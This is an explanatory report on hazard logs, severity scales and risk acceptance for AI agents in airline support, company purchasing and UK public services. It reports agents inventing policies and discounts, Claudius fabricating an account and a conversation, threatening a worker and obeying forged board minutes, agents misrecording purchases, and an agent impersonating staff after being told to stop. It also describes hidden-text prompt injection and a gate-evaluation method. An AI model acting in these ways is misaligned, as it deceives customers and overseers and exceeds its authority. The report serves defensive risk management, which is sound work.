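In two reported incidents, an agent invented a policy. In April 2025 the support bot for the AI coding tool Cursor told users about a one-device limit that didn't exist, and a co-founder had to correct it, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites an anonymous Reddit post about a British business whose chat assistant made up an 80 per cent discount, after which the customer placed an order for more than £8,000. The post is weak evidence that this happened, but a team listing hazards can still use it to consider whether its own agent could invent a discount.

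The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if their agent breaks the law. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the guidance requires regular monitoring, suitable human oversight and quick action when an agent goes wrong, with refund requests among the examples. Pinsent Masons adds that the CMA can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

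### Adapting the clinical steps

This section uses an invented British airline whose agent handles chats and phone calls, including 10,000 refund questions a month. Real airlines run much larger systems. Ryanair's AI handles 120,000 chats a day and closes 80 per cent of them without a person, according to PYMNTS's *Ryanair’s AI Resolves 80% of Customer Chats Without Humans*. Some of those closed chats may have been handled wrongly, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may leave without asking for a person. Ryanair tested five models on 12,000 real customer questions before choosing one. Even a model that answered all 12,000 correctly could mishandle about 30 of 120,000 chats a day.

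The invented airline starts by stating the agent's intended use. The agent answers questions about the airline's own fares, refunds and cancellations, and can refund up to £300 to the card used to pay for the booking. It cannot grant exceptions to policy or advise on visas or fitness to fly.

The people affected by the agent include everyone named on a booking, the person who paid, and staff who take the calls that the agent has mishandled. They also include people whose bookings somebody else wants to see, such as a woman whose former husband is trying to find out when she lands. The airline can also lose money by refunding people who were not entitled to a refund. It should record that loss separately so that nobody subtracts it from the customers' losses.

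A severity scale for this agent needs to cover several kinds of harm. In the illustrative scale below, a team would rate each hazard by the worst column that applies. Each limit is the maximum number of cases the airline will accept from any one hazard.

| Severity | Money lost by one customer | Personal data disclosed | Health and safety | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under £50 | A name | Annoyance; a repeated call | 300 a month |
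| Significant | £50 to £500 | Contact details or past journeys | Several hours of distress | 40 a month |
| Considerable | Over £500 and up to £5,000, or any loss that leaves someone unable to pay for food or rent | Passport, card or medical details | A night without shelter or medicine | 1 a month |
| Major | Over £5,000 | Travel plans, to someone the customer is hiding from | Serious injury or death | 1 in 20 years |

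Each row equates harms that have little in common. The third row equates losing £600 with spending a night on an airport floor, and somebody at the airline has to be willing to defend that. This row also allows for the customer's circumstances, because a £120 loss that a business traveller would barely notice could leave another customer unable to buy food.

The airline uses numerical limits because, as at the eye clinic, the NHS matrix can fail to show how well a control works. If a control cuts wrong answers about refunds from 200 a month to 30, the likelihood is still "very high", so a significant harm still scores 4. The NHS rule that raises the severity when several people suffer the harm wouldn't help, since nearly every fault in this agent affects several people.

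To accept a risk, the airline has to show that the risk is under the limit and that it has left out no reasonable control. For risks in the health and safety column, it uses the ALARP test. For money, it compares the cost of a control with the losses the control would prevent, and applies a presumption in the customer's favour.

### Who replaces the clinician

No single profession covers everything in this log. A clinical safety officer understands how patients come to harm and can lose their professional registration for approving a dishonest record. At an airline, the head of complaints probably best understands how customers lose out, because they read customers' letters. But a complaints manager has no professional registration to lose, and their promotion may depend on the executive who wants the agent launched.

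The airline can reduce this conflict by having the head of complaints report on safety matters to its chief lawyer instead of the commercial director, whose budget pays the refunds. The data protection officer should approve the entry about personal data, because data protection law bars an employer from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing that job. Someone who arranges assistance for disabled passengers should approve the entries about stranded and distressed people, because a complaints manager may learn of such cases only months later, if the passenger writes in.

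These three people approve the record. The customer operations director accepts minor and significant risks, and the chief executive accepts anything worse. *Who Is Liable for AI-Generated Customer Responses?* (Walker, 2026) recommends a similar division, with separate owners for accepting the risk, interpreting the rules, controlling how the system behaves and running it day to day. The article is trade journalism and gives no evidence that the division reduces errors, but it describes a familiar failure in which each department assumes that another is checking the agent.

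### Five entries in the log

These entries are illustrative, including the figures.

| Hazard | Likely causes | Worst realistic harm | Main controls | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-01: wrong refund advice | An old policy page is still among the agent's sources; the question involves two rules at once | A customer buys £2,000 of tickets expecting a refund that never comes | The agent must take refund rules from a lookup tool; each rule has an owner who keeps it current | 30 cases a month; accepted provisionally |
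| CS-02: refusal of a refund that is due | The agent takes "my flight was cancelled" to mean that the passenger cancelled | A family loses £1,800 and never complains | Software checks the flight's status before any refusal; staff recheck 400 refusals a month | Rate unknown; open |
| CS-03: disclosure of another customer's data | Two passengers share a surname; a former partner knows the booking reference | A violent former partner meets the passenger's flight | Software gives the agent only the booking of the person who passed the identity check; the customer's phone must confirm the check | Accepted by the chief executive |
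| CS-04: a vulnerable traveller left stranded | The airline cancels a late flight, and the agent offers a refund before a new flight or a hotel | An 80-year-old with diabetes spends the night in a terminal without insulin | The agent cannot refund a cancelled flight until the passenger has seen the alternatives; passengers who have booked assistance go to staff | Accepted by the chief executive |
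| CS-05: a distressed caller not passed to a person | The caller mentions suicide while asking about a refund; no staff are on duty | The caller dies | Separate software listens for signs of distress; the agent gives an emergency number and transfers the call | Not accepted at night |

For CS-02, the airline can't rely on complaints to measure the error rate. If one in ten wrongly refused customers complains and the airline receives eight justified complaints a month, it wrongly refuses about 80 people a month. The monthly check of 400 refusals gives a better estimate, provided staff pick the refusals at random and look at each booking, not only at the agent's explanation.

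The main control for CS-03 is that the software withholds other customers' bookings from the agent, so the agent can't reveal them however a request is worded. The remaining weak point is the identity check. A booking reference and a surname are often enough to open a booking, and a former partner may have both. The airline therefore also sends a code to the customer's phone, but this doesn't help if the former partner has the phone.

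In CS-04, the refund can cause the harm. When an airline in Britain cancels a flight, passengers can generally choose between a refund and a new flight, but taking the refund usually means losing the right to a hotel and meals while they wait. An agent built to issue refunds quickly may offer one to somebody who can't get home without the airline's help. If the airline measured only refund errors, it would count this as a success, since the passenger asked for a refund, was entitled to it and got it in two minutes.

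Distressed callers are more common in a refund queue than the last entry might suggest, because people ask about bereavement fares when a relative has just died or is dying. Walker suggests passing a customer to a person when the customer signals harm or confusion, when the conversation turns to health, money or legal threats, when the agent can't cite an approved policy, or when the customer asks for a promise, an exception or a refund. At this airline, the last trigger would send every refund request to staff and leave the agent with little to do. The airline therefore keeps the trigger for promises and exceptions but drops it for routine refunds of up to £300.

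The chief executive refuses to accept CS-05 at night because the transfer would reach an empty office. The phone agent therefore launches for the 14 hours a day when staff are on duty. Outside those hours, callers hear a recording with emergency numbers, as they did before the airline bought the agent.

### What an average loss hides

The launch decision on CS-01 depends on a short calculation. Customers ask 10,000 refund questions a month. Without the lookup tool, the agent answers 2 per cent of them wrongly, and each wrong answer costs the customer £120 on average.

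10,000 × 0.02 × £120 = £24,000 a month

With the tool, the agent answers 0.3 per cent wrongly.

10,000 × 0.003 × £120 = £3,600 a month

The tool appears to save customers £20,400 a month, so the airline should install it even if it costs several thousand pounds a month. Having staff check every answer might cost £40,000 a month and prevent at most the remaining £3,600 in customer losses, so the airline could reasonably decide against it.

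The £3,600 figure is right only if the remaining errors cost as much, on average, as the ones the tool removed. Suppose that 190 of the original 200 errors cost £20 each and the other ten cost £2,020 each, which also averages £120. A lookup tool is good at simple questions, while the expensive errors probably come from complicated ones, such as one about a group booking after a death in one of the families. If the tool removes 170 cheap errors and no expensive ones, the 30 that remain cost £20,600. The error rate falls by 85 per cent, but customers' losses fall by only 14 per cent. Each of the ten large losses also counts as "considerable" on the airline's scale, which allows one such loss a month. The airline should therefore list the largest losses individually in the log and test the complicated questions as a separate group.

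The remaining errors may also fall on a small group of customers. If 500 of the 10,000 questions come from people writing in Polish, and all 30 errors are among them, those customers get a wrong answer 6 per cent of the time, three times the overall rate before the airline added the tool.

The timing of errors can matter as much as their number. The agent answers about 330 refund questions a day, so an error rate of 0.3 per cent amounts to about 360 wrong answers a year. If someone loads the wrong fare table and nobody notices until the next morning, the agent can give nearly that many in a single day. A monthly report would show the problem too late. The airline could instead have software test the agent every hour with 50 questions whose answers are known, and stop it from answering refund questions if it gets more than two wrong.

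Even the 0.3 per cent is an estimate. If it comes from six wrong answers to 2,000 test questions, the true rate could be as high as 0.65 per cent, or 65 errors a month, which is above the limit of 40. The director therefore accepts CS-01 provisionally, for three months, during which staff check a random sample of 5,000 real answers against the fare rules. If the error rate in that sample exceeds the limit, the agent goes back to sending refund questions to people.

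### Judging a change from the logs

The airline will keep changing the agent after launch, perhaps by tightening a check or accepting a new model from the supplier. Trying each change on live customers exposes them to the risk the airline wants to measure. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for determining how much an organisation can learn about a proposed change from its existing logs, and which extra tests it needs.

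The method measures loss per episode, which is one recorded run of the agent. The loss depends on whether the agent failed at the task, whether it caused harm, and how much computing it used. Harm means an action that breaks a policy declared in advance. In the airline experiments, it was a change to the booking database that broke the airline's written rules. Air Canada's chatbot did no harm by that definition, because it gave bad advice but changed no booking. The method works with any declared loss, so an airline using it for CS-01 would have to count false answers as harm, and preferably record the amount each customer lost.

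Zhao and colleagues focus mainly on changes to a gate, software that can block an agent's action before it takes effect. A second model scores each proposed action for risk, and the gate blocks those that score above a threshold. To assess a stricter gate, the organisation replays each logged episode and looks for the first action the new gate would have blocked.

If there is no such action, the logged outcome stands. If the new gate would have ended the episode, the organisation applies the value it declared beforehand for stopped episodes. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task, keep any harm the agent had already done, and assume no harm afterwards. A gate that blocks the action but lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because the log has no record of what the agent would have done next. The method therefore gives a range: if q is the share of all episodes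 already known to be harmful, and m is the share that cannot be classified from the log, the harm rate under the new gate lies between q and q + m.

The invented airline's change might be a check that rejects any answer about refunds that doesn't cite a rule and makes the agent try again. Staff have marked last month's 10,000 answers as right or wrong. The new check would have accepted 9,400 of them, 18 of which were wrong. It would have rejected the other 600, and the log doesn't show how the agent would have answered on another try, so the month could have had anywhere from 18 to 618 wrong answers. The limit of 40 lies inside that range, so the airline can't decide from the log alone. It then restores a copy of its system to the point just before each of the 600 rejections and lets the agent continue. If seven of the new answers are wrong, the total is 25, with a 95 per cent upper bound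 of about 35, which is below the limit, so the change passes.

Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on coding tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no damage. They declared in advance that they would approve a gate only if, at 95 per cent confidence, the harm rate was at most 25 per cent and the success rate at least 37 per cent. Those thresholds suit a laboratory but would be far too lax for an airline. They used one log of 7,200 episodes to assess two gates that let the agent retry.

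| Gate | Harm rate from the log alone | After rerunning unsettled episodes | In live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, but the reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs. Given an existing log, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The researchers worked out the size of that test afterwards. The shortcut of treating every blocked action as the end of the episode gives gate 1 a harm rate just under 25 per cent, which would have led to approval if taken at face value.

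The method also predicted results for simulated airline customers, though Zhao and colleagues did not apply the approval rule there. Across 1,200 episodes, replaying the log predicted a harm rate of 46.3 per cent for a gate that stops the agent, and the live rate was 46.2 per cent. For a gate that allows retries, the prediction after 159 reruns and the live rate were both 49.8 per cent. The harm rates are high because the agent ran on a small model, so they are no guide to the agents that airlines use. The first result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the gate that stops the agent reduced harm by only about 5 percentage points and the researchers had decided to count any prediction within 3 points as a match.

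Reruns would be harder for a real airline than they were for the researchers. The airline can restore its booking database, but it can't know how a customer would have reacted to a different conversation. The customer might have become angry or given up. The airline would therefore need simulated customers, and it would have to check that they behave enough like its real ones.

The airline should also log the time of each answer and payment, as well as how the chat ended. On one set of 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could show that a stopping gate kept harm to at most 6.4 per cent if the log recorded when each harm occurred. Without the timing, they could show only that harm was at most 15.9 per cent, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have acted before or after the harm.

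Replay is also valid only if nothing else about the agent changes. When the researchers substituted a new model, it behaved differently from the old one in all 99 episodes they tried, so they could not use the old log to determine the outcome of any of them. An airline whose supplier replaces the model has to go back to testing. Telling the agent about the gate can also change its behaviour. A stopping gate ended 181 of 400 episodes when the agent's instructions mentioned it, compared with 153 when they did not.

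The assumption most likely to mislead an airline is that a stopped episode causes no further harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the harm rate in one of their coding experiments depends on this assumption. The gate appeared to cut harm to 3.9 per cent, but it also stopped 37.2 per cent of episodes before any harm had occurred. If a share p of those later led to harm, the true harm rate would be 3.9 + 37.2p per cent, which passes 10 per cent once p exceeds about one in six. A stopped coding task may well be harmless, but a gate that ends a chat with the stranded passenger in CS-04 leaves that person in the terminal without insulin. Before the airline approves such a gate, staff should follow up a sample of stopped chats to find out what happened to the passengers.

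## Purchasing: agents that choose suppliers and spend money

A purchasing agent may choose the goods, the supplier and the price, and then commit its company to pay. This gives it more discretion than an airline's agent that pays refunds under rules the airline has written. If the purchasing agent chooses badly, its company usually loses first. Managers may therefore find this risk easier to accept than a risk to patients or passengers, but a bad choice can also harm suppliers and the people who depend on the goods.

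### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the agent, Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was told to make a profit. It could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler, so the trial tested how the agent coped with difficult customers but not with dishonest suppliers.

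The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius made a large purchase of metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it was offering them again within days of announcing that it would stop. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service.

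Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful shop. Claudius ran on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, could see what each item had cost, and could take a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. The improved results therefore don't show how it would have done without human approval.

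Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered someone a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage. A spending limit would probably not have prevented either action, since the contract covered only $260 of onions.

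The Wall Street Journal then tried the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed a person's approval for its orders, but could later spend up to $80 per order without approval. According to the reporter's account, republished in To Vima, it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation costs several times $80, so presumably either somebody approved the purchase or the limit didn't work.

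The newer version, with Cash in charge, did better until a journalist produced a forged company document and forged board minutes. The minutes suspended Cash's "approval authorities" and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted them, and everything in the machine became free again. Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers customers.

### What later trials add

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying people probably couldn't run the original vending machine much better than its AI agent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested a newer agent, Vendo. One journalist sent it a request in a fake letter on hotel letterhead, and it refused. The refusal is encouraging, but it was only one attempt. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought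 when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where the agent runs on Google's Gemini, has had similar trouble. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish uses. On some days it missed the bakeries' deadline, and staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Petersson blames the limit on how much text the model can process at once, because it loses orders that no longer fit. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that the agent bought 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove.

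Andon Labs runs these businesses to find failures, and current models are much more capable than those in the 2025 trials, so the error rates are a poor guide to a purchasing agent bought today. The kinds of error are still useful for a hazard log, especially since many of the errors involved sums too small for a spending limit to stop.

### Agents in company purchasing

Companies already let software settle some purchasing decisions. After a company places an order, the supplier often asks to change the date, quantity or price. In live customer data published by SourceDay (2026), which sells purchasing software to manufacturers and distributors, the software identified 597,000 such requests that it could have settled automatically. Customers let it settle 52,000 of them, or about 9 per cent. Each customer sets its own tolerances. Common recommendations included accepting a delay of less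 than a week, a lower price, or a small price increase.

SourceDay says its customers resolve the automated changes about 30 hours faster, but a customer also needs to know how many of the 52,000 changes a competent buyer would have refused. Small price increases need particular care because they can accumulate. A supplier that raises its price by 2 per cent every month stays within a 2 per cent tolerance each time but charges 27 per cent more after a year, so the software should compare each new price with the original one.

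Other vendors offer agents with wider authority. Fairmarkit says its system can handle routine purchases without a person, and names Emirates Flight Catering as a customer that uses its agent to source maintenance goods such as conveyor parts. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* describes an agent that can award work to haulage firms within limits set by the customer. Customers can start by having the agent only recommend firms, so they can compare its choices with their buyers' before accepting any risk.

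AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now lets software accept offers on its online marketplace (AWS, 2026). In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, Shao (2026) reports that companies can give an agent a budget and rules for which purchases need a person's approval. The AWS vice-president responsible says the buyer has to set those rules. An executive at another software company expects people to stay involved in deals worth millions and agents to take over more of the small, frequent purchases. A mistake in a small purchase costs little, but an agent can repeat it many times before anyone checks.

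### A hazard log for a purchasing agent

There is little public evidence that companies keep formal hazard logs for purchasing agents. Neither of Anthropic's reports on Project Vend includes a hazard log or names a person who accepted the residual risk. Software suppliers describe controls such as budgets, approval rules and audit trails, but readers can't learn from a list of controls which hazards they address or how well they work. Companies may well keep hazard logs private because a detailed one would help a fraudster.

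The log below is therefore illustrative. It belongs to an invented British company with 30 care homes, whose agent buys food, gloves, linen and repairs.

| Hazard | Cause | Who is harmed | Control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-01: payment to altered bank details | A fraudster writes in a supplier's name and gives a new account number | The company, which may pay twice; the supplier, who waits for the money | The agent cannot edit bank details; staff ring the supplier on a number already on file | Software refuses every attempted edit in tests; a record of the call for every real change |
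| P-02: unauthorised commitment | The agent accepts a contract that renews automatically, or writes "agreed" in an email | The company; a supplier who turns down other work | Only a numbered purchase order commits the company, and suppliers know this; staff accept any non-standard terms | Test negotiations in which the supplier presses for a promise; a monthly search of sent emails |
| P-03: order split to stay below the approval limit | The agent finds that two £4,500 orders go through faster than one for £9,000 | The company, which loses a check on large purchases; suppliers who would have bid for the whole job | Software adds up related orders over 30 days and applies the limit to the total | The share of planted splits that the software catches, including splits between two suppliers or two homes |
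| P-04: biased choice of supplier | The agent favours well-known names, or the first bid it reads | Small suppliers; the company, which overpays; residents, if quality falls | Written criteria; software hides names and shuffles the bids | The same bids run repeatedly with names and order changed, and the share of awards that change |
| P-05: instructions hidden in a supplier's document | White text in a quotation tells the agent to choose that supplier or send it the rival bids | The company; rival suppliers, whose prices leak | A separate program with no power to buy or send email copies prices and dates into fixed fields; the agent never sees the document | Attacks by testers who know how the controls work, and the number that change an order or leak a price |

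The evidence for P-01 can be the strongest, because software can block changes to bank details however convincing the fraudulent letter is. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* also suggests verifying new bank details through a process outside the agent's control. The remaining weak point is the phone call to check the details, because a busy member of staff may ring the number on the letter.

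The rule about purchase orders may not settle every dispute under P-02. A supplier could argue that the company let its agent negotiate and that an emailed promise looked binding. The company should therefore check the agent's emails as well as its orders for promises.

A manager who splits an order usually knows that it breaks the rules, but an agent may do it because its instructions reward fast delivery, so the control for P-03 should check the total, whatever the reason for the split. P-04 is harder because no software can recognise a biased choice from a single award. Suppose the testers run 200 sets of bids twice, changing only the suppliers' names, and the winner changes in 18. Some of those changes may be random, so they also need to run the unchanged bids twice and compare the results.

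The trials suggest adding a sixth entry, for orders that the agent forgets, repeats or records without placing. A missed order left the café without sandwiches for a day. A similar mistake at a care home could leave staff without gloves for washing residents, so a system that seems to pose only financial risks could also endanger health.

### What a £5,000 limit permits

The company lets the agent place orders of up to £5,000 without approval. It places about 40 a day. These figures are illustrative too.

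£5,000 × 40 = £200,000 a day

The limit permits a loss of £200,000 in a day, and a person who signs to accept the limit also accepts that possibility. Nobody expects to lose that much, because most orders are for a few hundred pounds and the homes normally spend about £12,000 a day. But the loss could be even larger, because the £200,000 figure assumes the agent places only the 40 orders the homes usually need. If a fault made it repeat every order ten times, it could commit £2 million in a day without breaking the rule.

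If the payment software enforces a daily cap of £20,000, the agent cannot spend more than that in a day, however many orders it places. The possible loss also depends on how soon somebody notices the problem.

| Limits | One day | Five days, if staff check weekly |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 an order, 40 orders a day | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
| The same, with a £20,000 daily cap | £20,000 | £100,000 |

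With the cap, the person signing relies on the payment software to enforce the daily maximum and on staff to find a problem within the week, rather than on the agent to behave normally. The cap doesn't prevent a slow loss. If the agent bought £8,000 of unnecessary goods a day on top of the usual £12,000, it would waste £2 million over 250 working days without ever exceeding the cap.

The cap also has to count everything the company has promised to pay. A three-year software contract at £400 a month costs £14,400 in total, but an agent that counts only today's payment would treat it as a £400 order. The cap creates a hazard too, because mistaken orders for garden furniture could use up the £20,000 by ten in the morning and leave the agent unable to buy food or gloves that afternoon. The homes need a way to order essentials through a person.

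### Delegated authority, separation of duties and audit

Companies already control spending through delegated authority, under which the board sets the largest sum each manager may commit. Suppose the care company's purchasing manager may commit up to £25,000. Whether the manager can sign off an agent with a £5,000 limit depends on the total the agent could commit before somebody stops it. With the daily cap and a check every evening, that total is £20,000, which the manager can accept. If the check is weekly, it rises to £100,000 and the decision belongs to the finance director.

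The same calculation is worth doing for any product that lets an agent spend money. Ramp's *Finance for companies that run on agents* shows an agent with an owner, a weekly budget of $10,000, five approved merchants and a rule that payments over $500 need approval. That agent could spend its whole budget in 20 payments of $500 without asking anyone, so its owner should be someone with the authority to commit $10,000.

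Separation of duties means that no single person can choose a supplier, enter its bank details, confirm that the goods arrived and release the money, so fraud takes at least two people. An agent that does all four jobs removes this protection, and one successful hidden instruction could be enough for a fraud. AWS offers a control, older than its purchasing agents, that stops anyone from subscribing to a product without a valid purchase order. It should work for agents too, as long as the agent can't issue the purchase order itself.

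Giving the second job to another agent may not help much. Cash was supposed to supervise Claudius, and the same forged minutes fooled both. Andon Labs' San Francisco shop seems to have had even less separation. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, the agent that manages the shop, describes researching and approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without a human approving them first. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, as Vendo's false purchase records show. At the care homes, a staff member should therefore count the boxes at the door, and the payment software should release money only when the order, delivery record and invoice match.

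A human approver needs testing as well. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the company Make, told ITPro that if people approve 99 per cent of an agent's proposals, the approval is probably a rubber stamp. But a lower approval rate doesn't ensure good decisions. Cash approved about eight requests in nine, and the refunds and credits it allowed still cost the shop revenue. Rather than rely on the approval rate, the care company could plant ten bad orders among a month's genuine ones and count how many the approver stops.

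Audit is a later check by someone who neither placed the orders nor designed the controls. The auditor needs a record that the agent can't edit and that identifies who acted. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the Stockholm agent wrote to alcohol licensing officials under an employee's name and, after being told to stop, did it again under another employee's name. An auditor relying on those emails would have questioned the wrong people. The care company's agent should have its own account and be unable to send messages from anyone else's.

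### Whether the budget holder can accept the risk

There is a good argument for letting the purchasing manager accept the risk. The manager knows what the homes need, can narrow the agent's permissions the same afternoon, and holds the budget that will shrink if the agent wastes money. A finance director who sees one summary a month may know much less about the hazards.

But the manager may also have promised to save two buyers' salaries by using the agent, and some of the harm falls outside the manager's budget. A laundry firm that doesn't get paid because of P-01 may be unable to pay its staff. A local bakery that loses a contract because of P-04 may never find out why. If the gloves don't arrive, residents and care workers bear the risk.

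The budget holder can therefore reasonably accept losses that fall on their own budget, up to the total they have authority to commit. At the care company, the purchasing manager accepts the risk of ordinary overbuying, subject to the daily cap and an evening check. The finance director accepts P-01, P-02, P-03 and P-05 because they involve fraud or could weaken the company's financial controls. The managing director accepts P-04 because the manager who chose the agent has little reason to look for suppliers it treated unfairly. The managing director also accepts the risk of missed deliveries, after the head of care has checked that entry. The head of internal audit accepts none of these risks, to avoid auditing their own decisions.

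A business with one owner can't divide the work this way. The owner holds the budget, bears most of the loss and has to accept the risk. The owner can still have an outside bookkeeper control changes to bank details and compare the agent's orders with the bank statement every week.

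## Government services: a named owner and numerical thresholds

Unlike a business owner, who usually bears most of the loss if a purchasing agent goes wrong, an official who accepts the risk of an agent in a government service does so for other people, who often have no other provider. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), the UK government's operating model for such services, sets out who decides what and on what evidence. It makes one named official accountable for the decision to go live and gives numerical thresholds for the service to meet.

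### Whether the operating model is binding

A department should treat the operating model as a reference document, which it can choose to adopt as its own policy. Version 1.0, from May 2026, is labelled "reference release". The page that links to it, the UK government's *AI Technology Enablement*, is an alpha version and carries a warning that it isn't an official GOV.UK page and may change. Parts of the operating model are nevertheless worded like binding policy. It lists seven "mandatory commitments" for every AI service in the UK public sector, and under its terms departments may not relax its thresholds without approval from an AI Governance Board.

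Other rules require departments to meet some of the commitments. For example, data protection law can require a privacy impact assessment. According to the UK government's *AI governance*, all departments and certain arm's-length bodies must also use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public record of the algorithmic tools behind their decisions.

The operating model takes its risk categories from the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which has been on GOV.UK since September. The toolkit is official guidance meant as a starting point, and departments are supposed to replace its sample levels of acceptable risk with their own.

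### Four tiers and nine kinds of risk

Suppose a department pays a weekly benefit to people who look after a disabled relative. It wants an agent to answer the 100,000 questions carers ask each year and to update their records when they move house or start a job. The department first puts the service in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Typical uses | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching non-personal content; internal lookups | Basic tests; usage logs |
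| R2, medium | Drafting and summarising for staff; non-binding guidance | Bias screening; light adversarial testing; alerts if performance drifts |
| R3, high | Benefits triage; advice with real consequences for citizens | Formal validation; expert panels; full adversarial testing; human review |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences; vulnerable groups; statutory functions | Independent assurance; external audit; a kill switch; recertification every quarter |

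The carers' agent is hard to assign to a tier. Benefits triage is an R3 use, but many carers and their relatives are vulnerable, which suggests R4. The service's product owner is accountable for the choice, although a technologist and a safety lead do the analysis. A product owner with a launch date has a reason to prefer R3, where the thresholds are laxer, so someone outside the service should confirm the tier.

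The team also checks the service for nine categories of risk. For each, the UK government sets a position on a five-point scale (averse, minimal, cautious, open, eager) and names events that should pause the service.

| Category | Position | Examples of events that trigger a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Open | Spending runs at more than 1.5 times the business case |
| Legal and regulatory compliance | Minimal | The team leaves a privacy or equality finding above "low" unresolved |
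| Transparency and explainability | Cautious | The public record is missing or out of date (R2 and above) |
| Fairness | Minimal | The gap between groups widens over two monitoring cycles |
| Accountability and governance | Cautious | The accountable official changes and there is no handover within ten working days |
| Contestability and redress | Cautious | More than 5% of redress cases miss the agreed standard |
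| Technical robustness | Open | A drift alert lasts more than one cycle without action |
| Security | Averse | Any incident of the highest severity; a known software flaw affecting the model |
| People and the environment | Minimal | A safeguarding incident |

These categories cover much more than the NHS standards do. The hospital patient's wasted £38 train fare and the disclosure of another patient's diagnosis would both fall under them. The trigger for a change of official is also useful, because a service can easily keep running after the person who accepted its risks has changed jobs.

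The toolkit's "averse" position on security is harder to apply. It means no tolerance for threats such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. No department can meet that standard for an agent that reads carers' letters. The operating model sets a more realistic minimum, which rules out only "unmitigated" prompt injection risk, so someone still has to record and accept the risk that remains after mitigation.

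The toolkit's scoring method also needs care. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, but the toolkit doesn't specify whether to count the cost to each citizen or the total. Suppose the agent wrongly tells 100 carers a year that they can't backdate a claim, and each loses £1,500. Each carer's loss scores 2 for impact (minor), because it is between £1,000 and £5,000, but the £150,000 total scores 5 (catastrophic), because it is above £100,000. On the same scale, a loss of £900 is negligible and a delay of 25 hours is catastrophic, although many carers would rather wait a day than lose £900.

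### The senior responsible owner and the evidence

A service goes through four phases, with a decision at the end of each. In the pilot, the team checks that the idea is worth pursuing and compares it with alternatives that don't use AI. In the managed beta, a limited group tries the service under controlled conditions. In the beta, the team finds out whether the service is safe with real users and real data, and rehearses restoring an earlier version. In the live phase, the team tests whether it stays safe at scale, including when the AI fails or changes. Good results from a pilot with 20 patient volunteers therefore don't justify a launch to every carer in the country.

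The senior responsible owner, the single official accountable for the service, decides whether it goes live. They can approve the launch, limit it, delay it or send the service back for reassessment. In a limited launch, the carers' agent might answer questions while staff make any changes to records.

The operating model is inconsistent about how much of this decision belongs to the owner. Its chart of responsibilities makes the owner accountable and lists the departmental assurance board only as consulted. Elsewhere the board "approves go-live", and services at R3 and R4 need its sign-off. A department can reconcile the two by requiring the board's approval before the owner decides. It should put this rule in writing before launch, or the owner and the board may each say afterwards that the other accepted the risk.

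Unlike an NHS clinical safety officer, the owner doesn't need a professional qualification. The owner is accountable within government, which is different from the personal liability some finance executives face. The quality of the decision therefore depends heavily on the evidence the owner sees.

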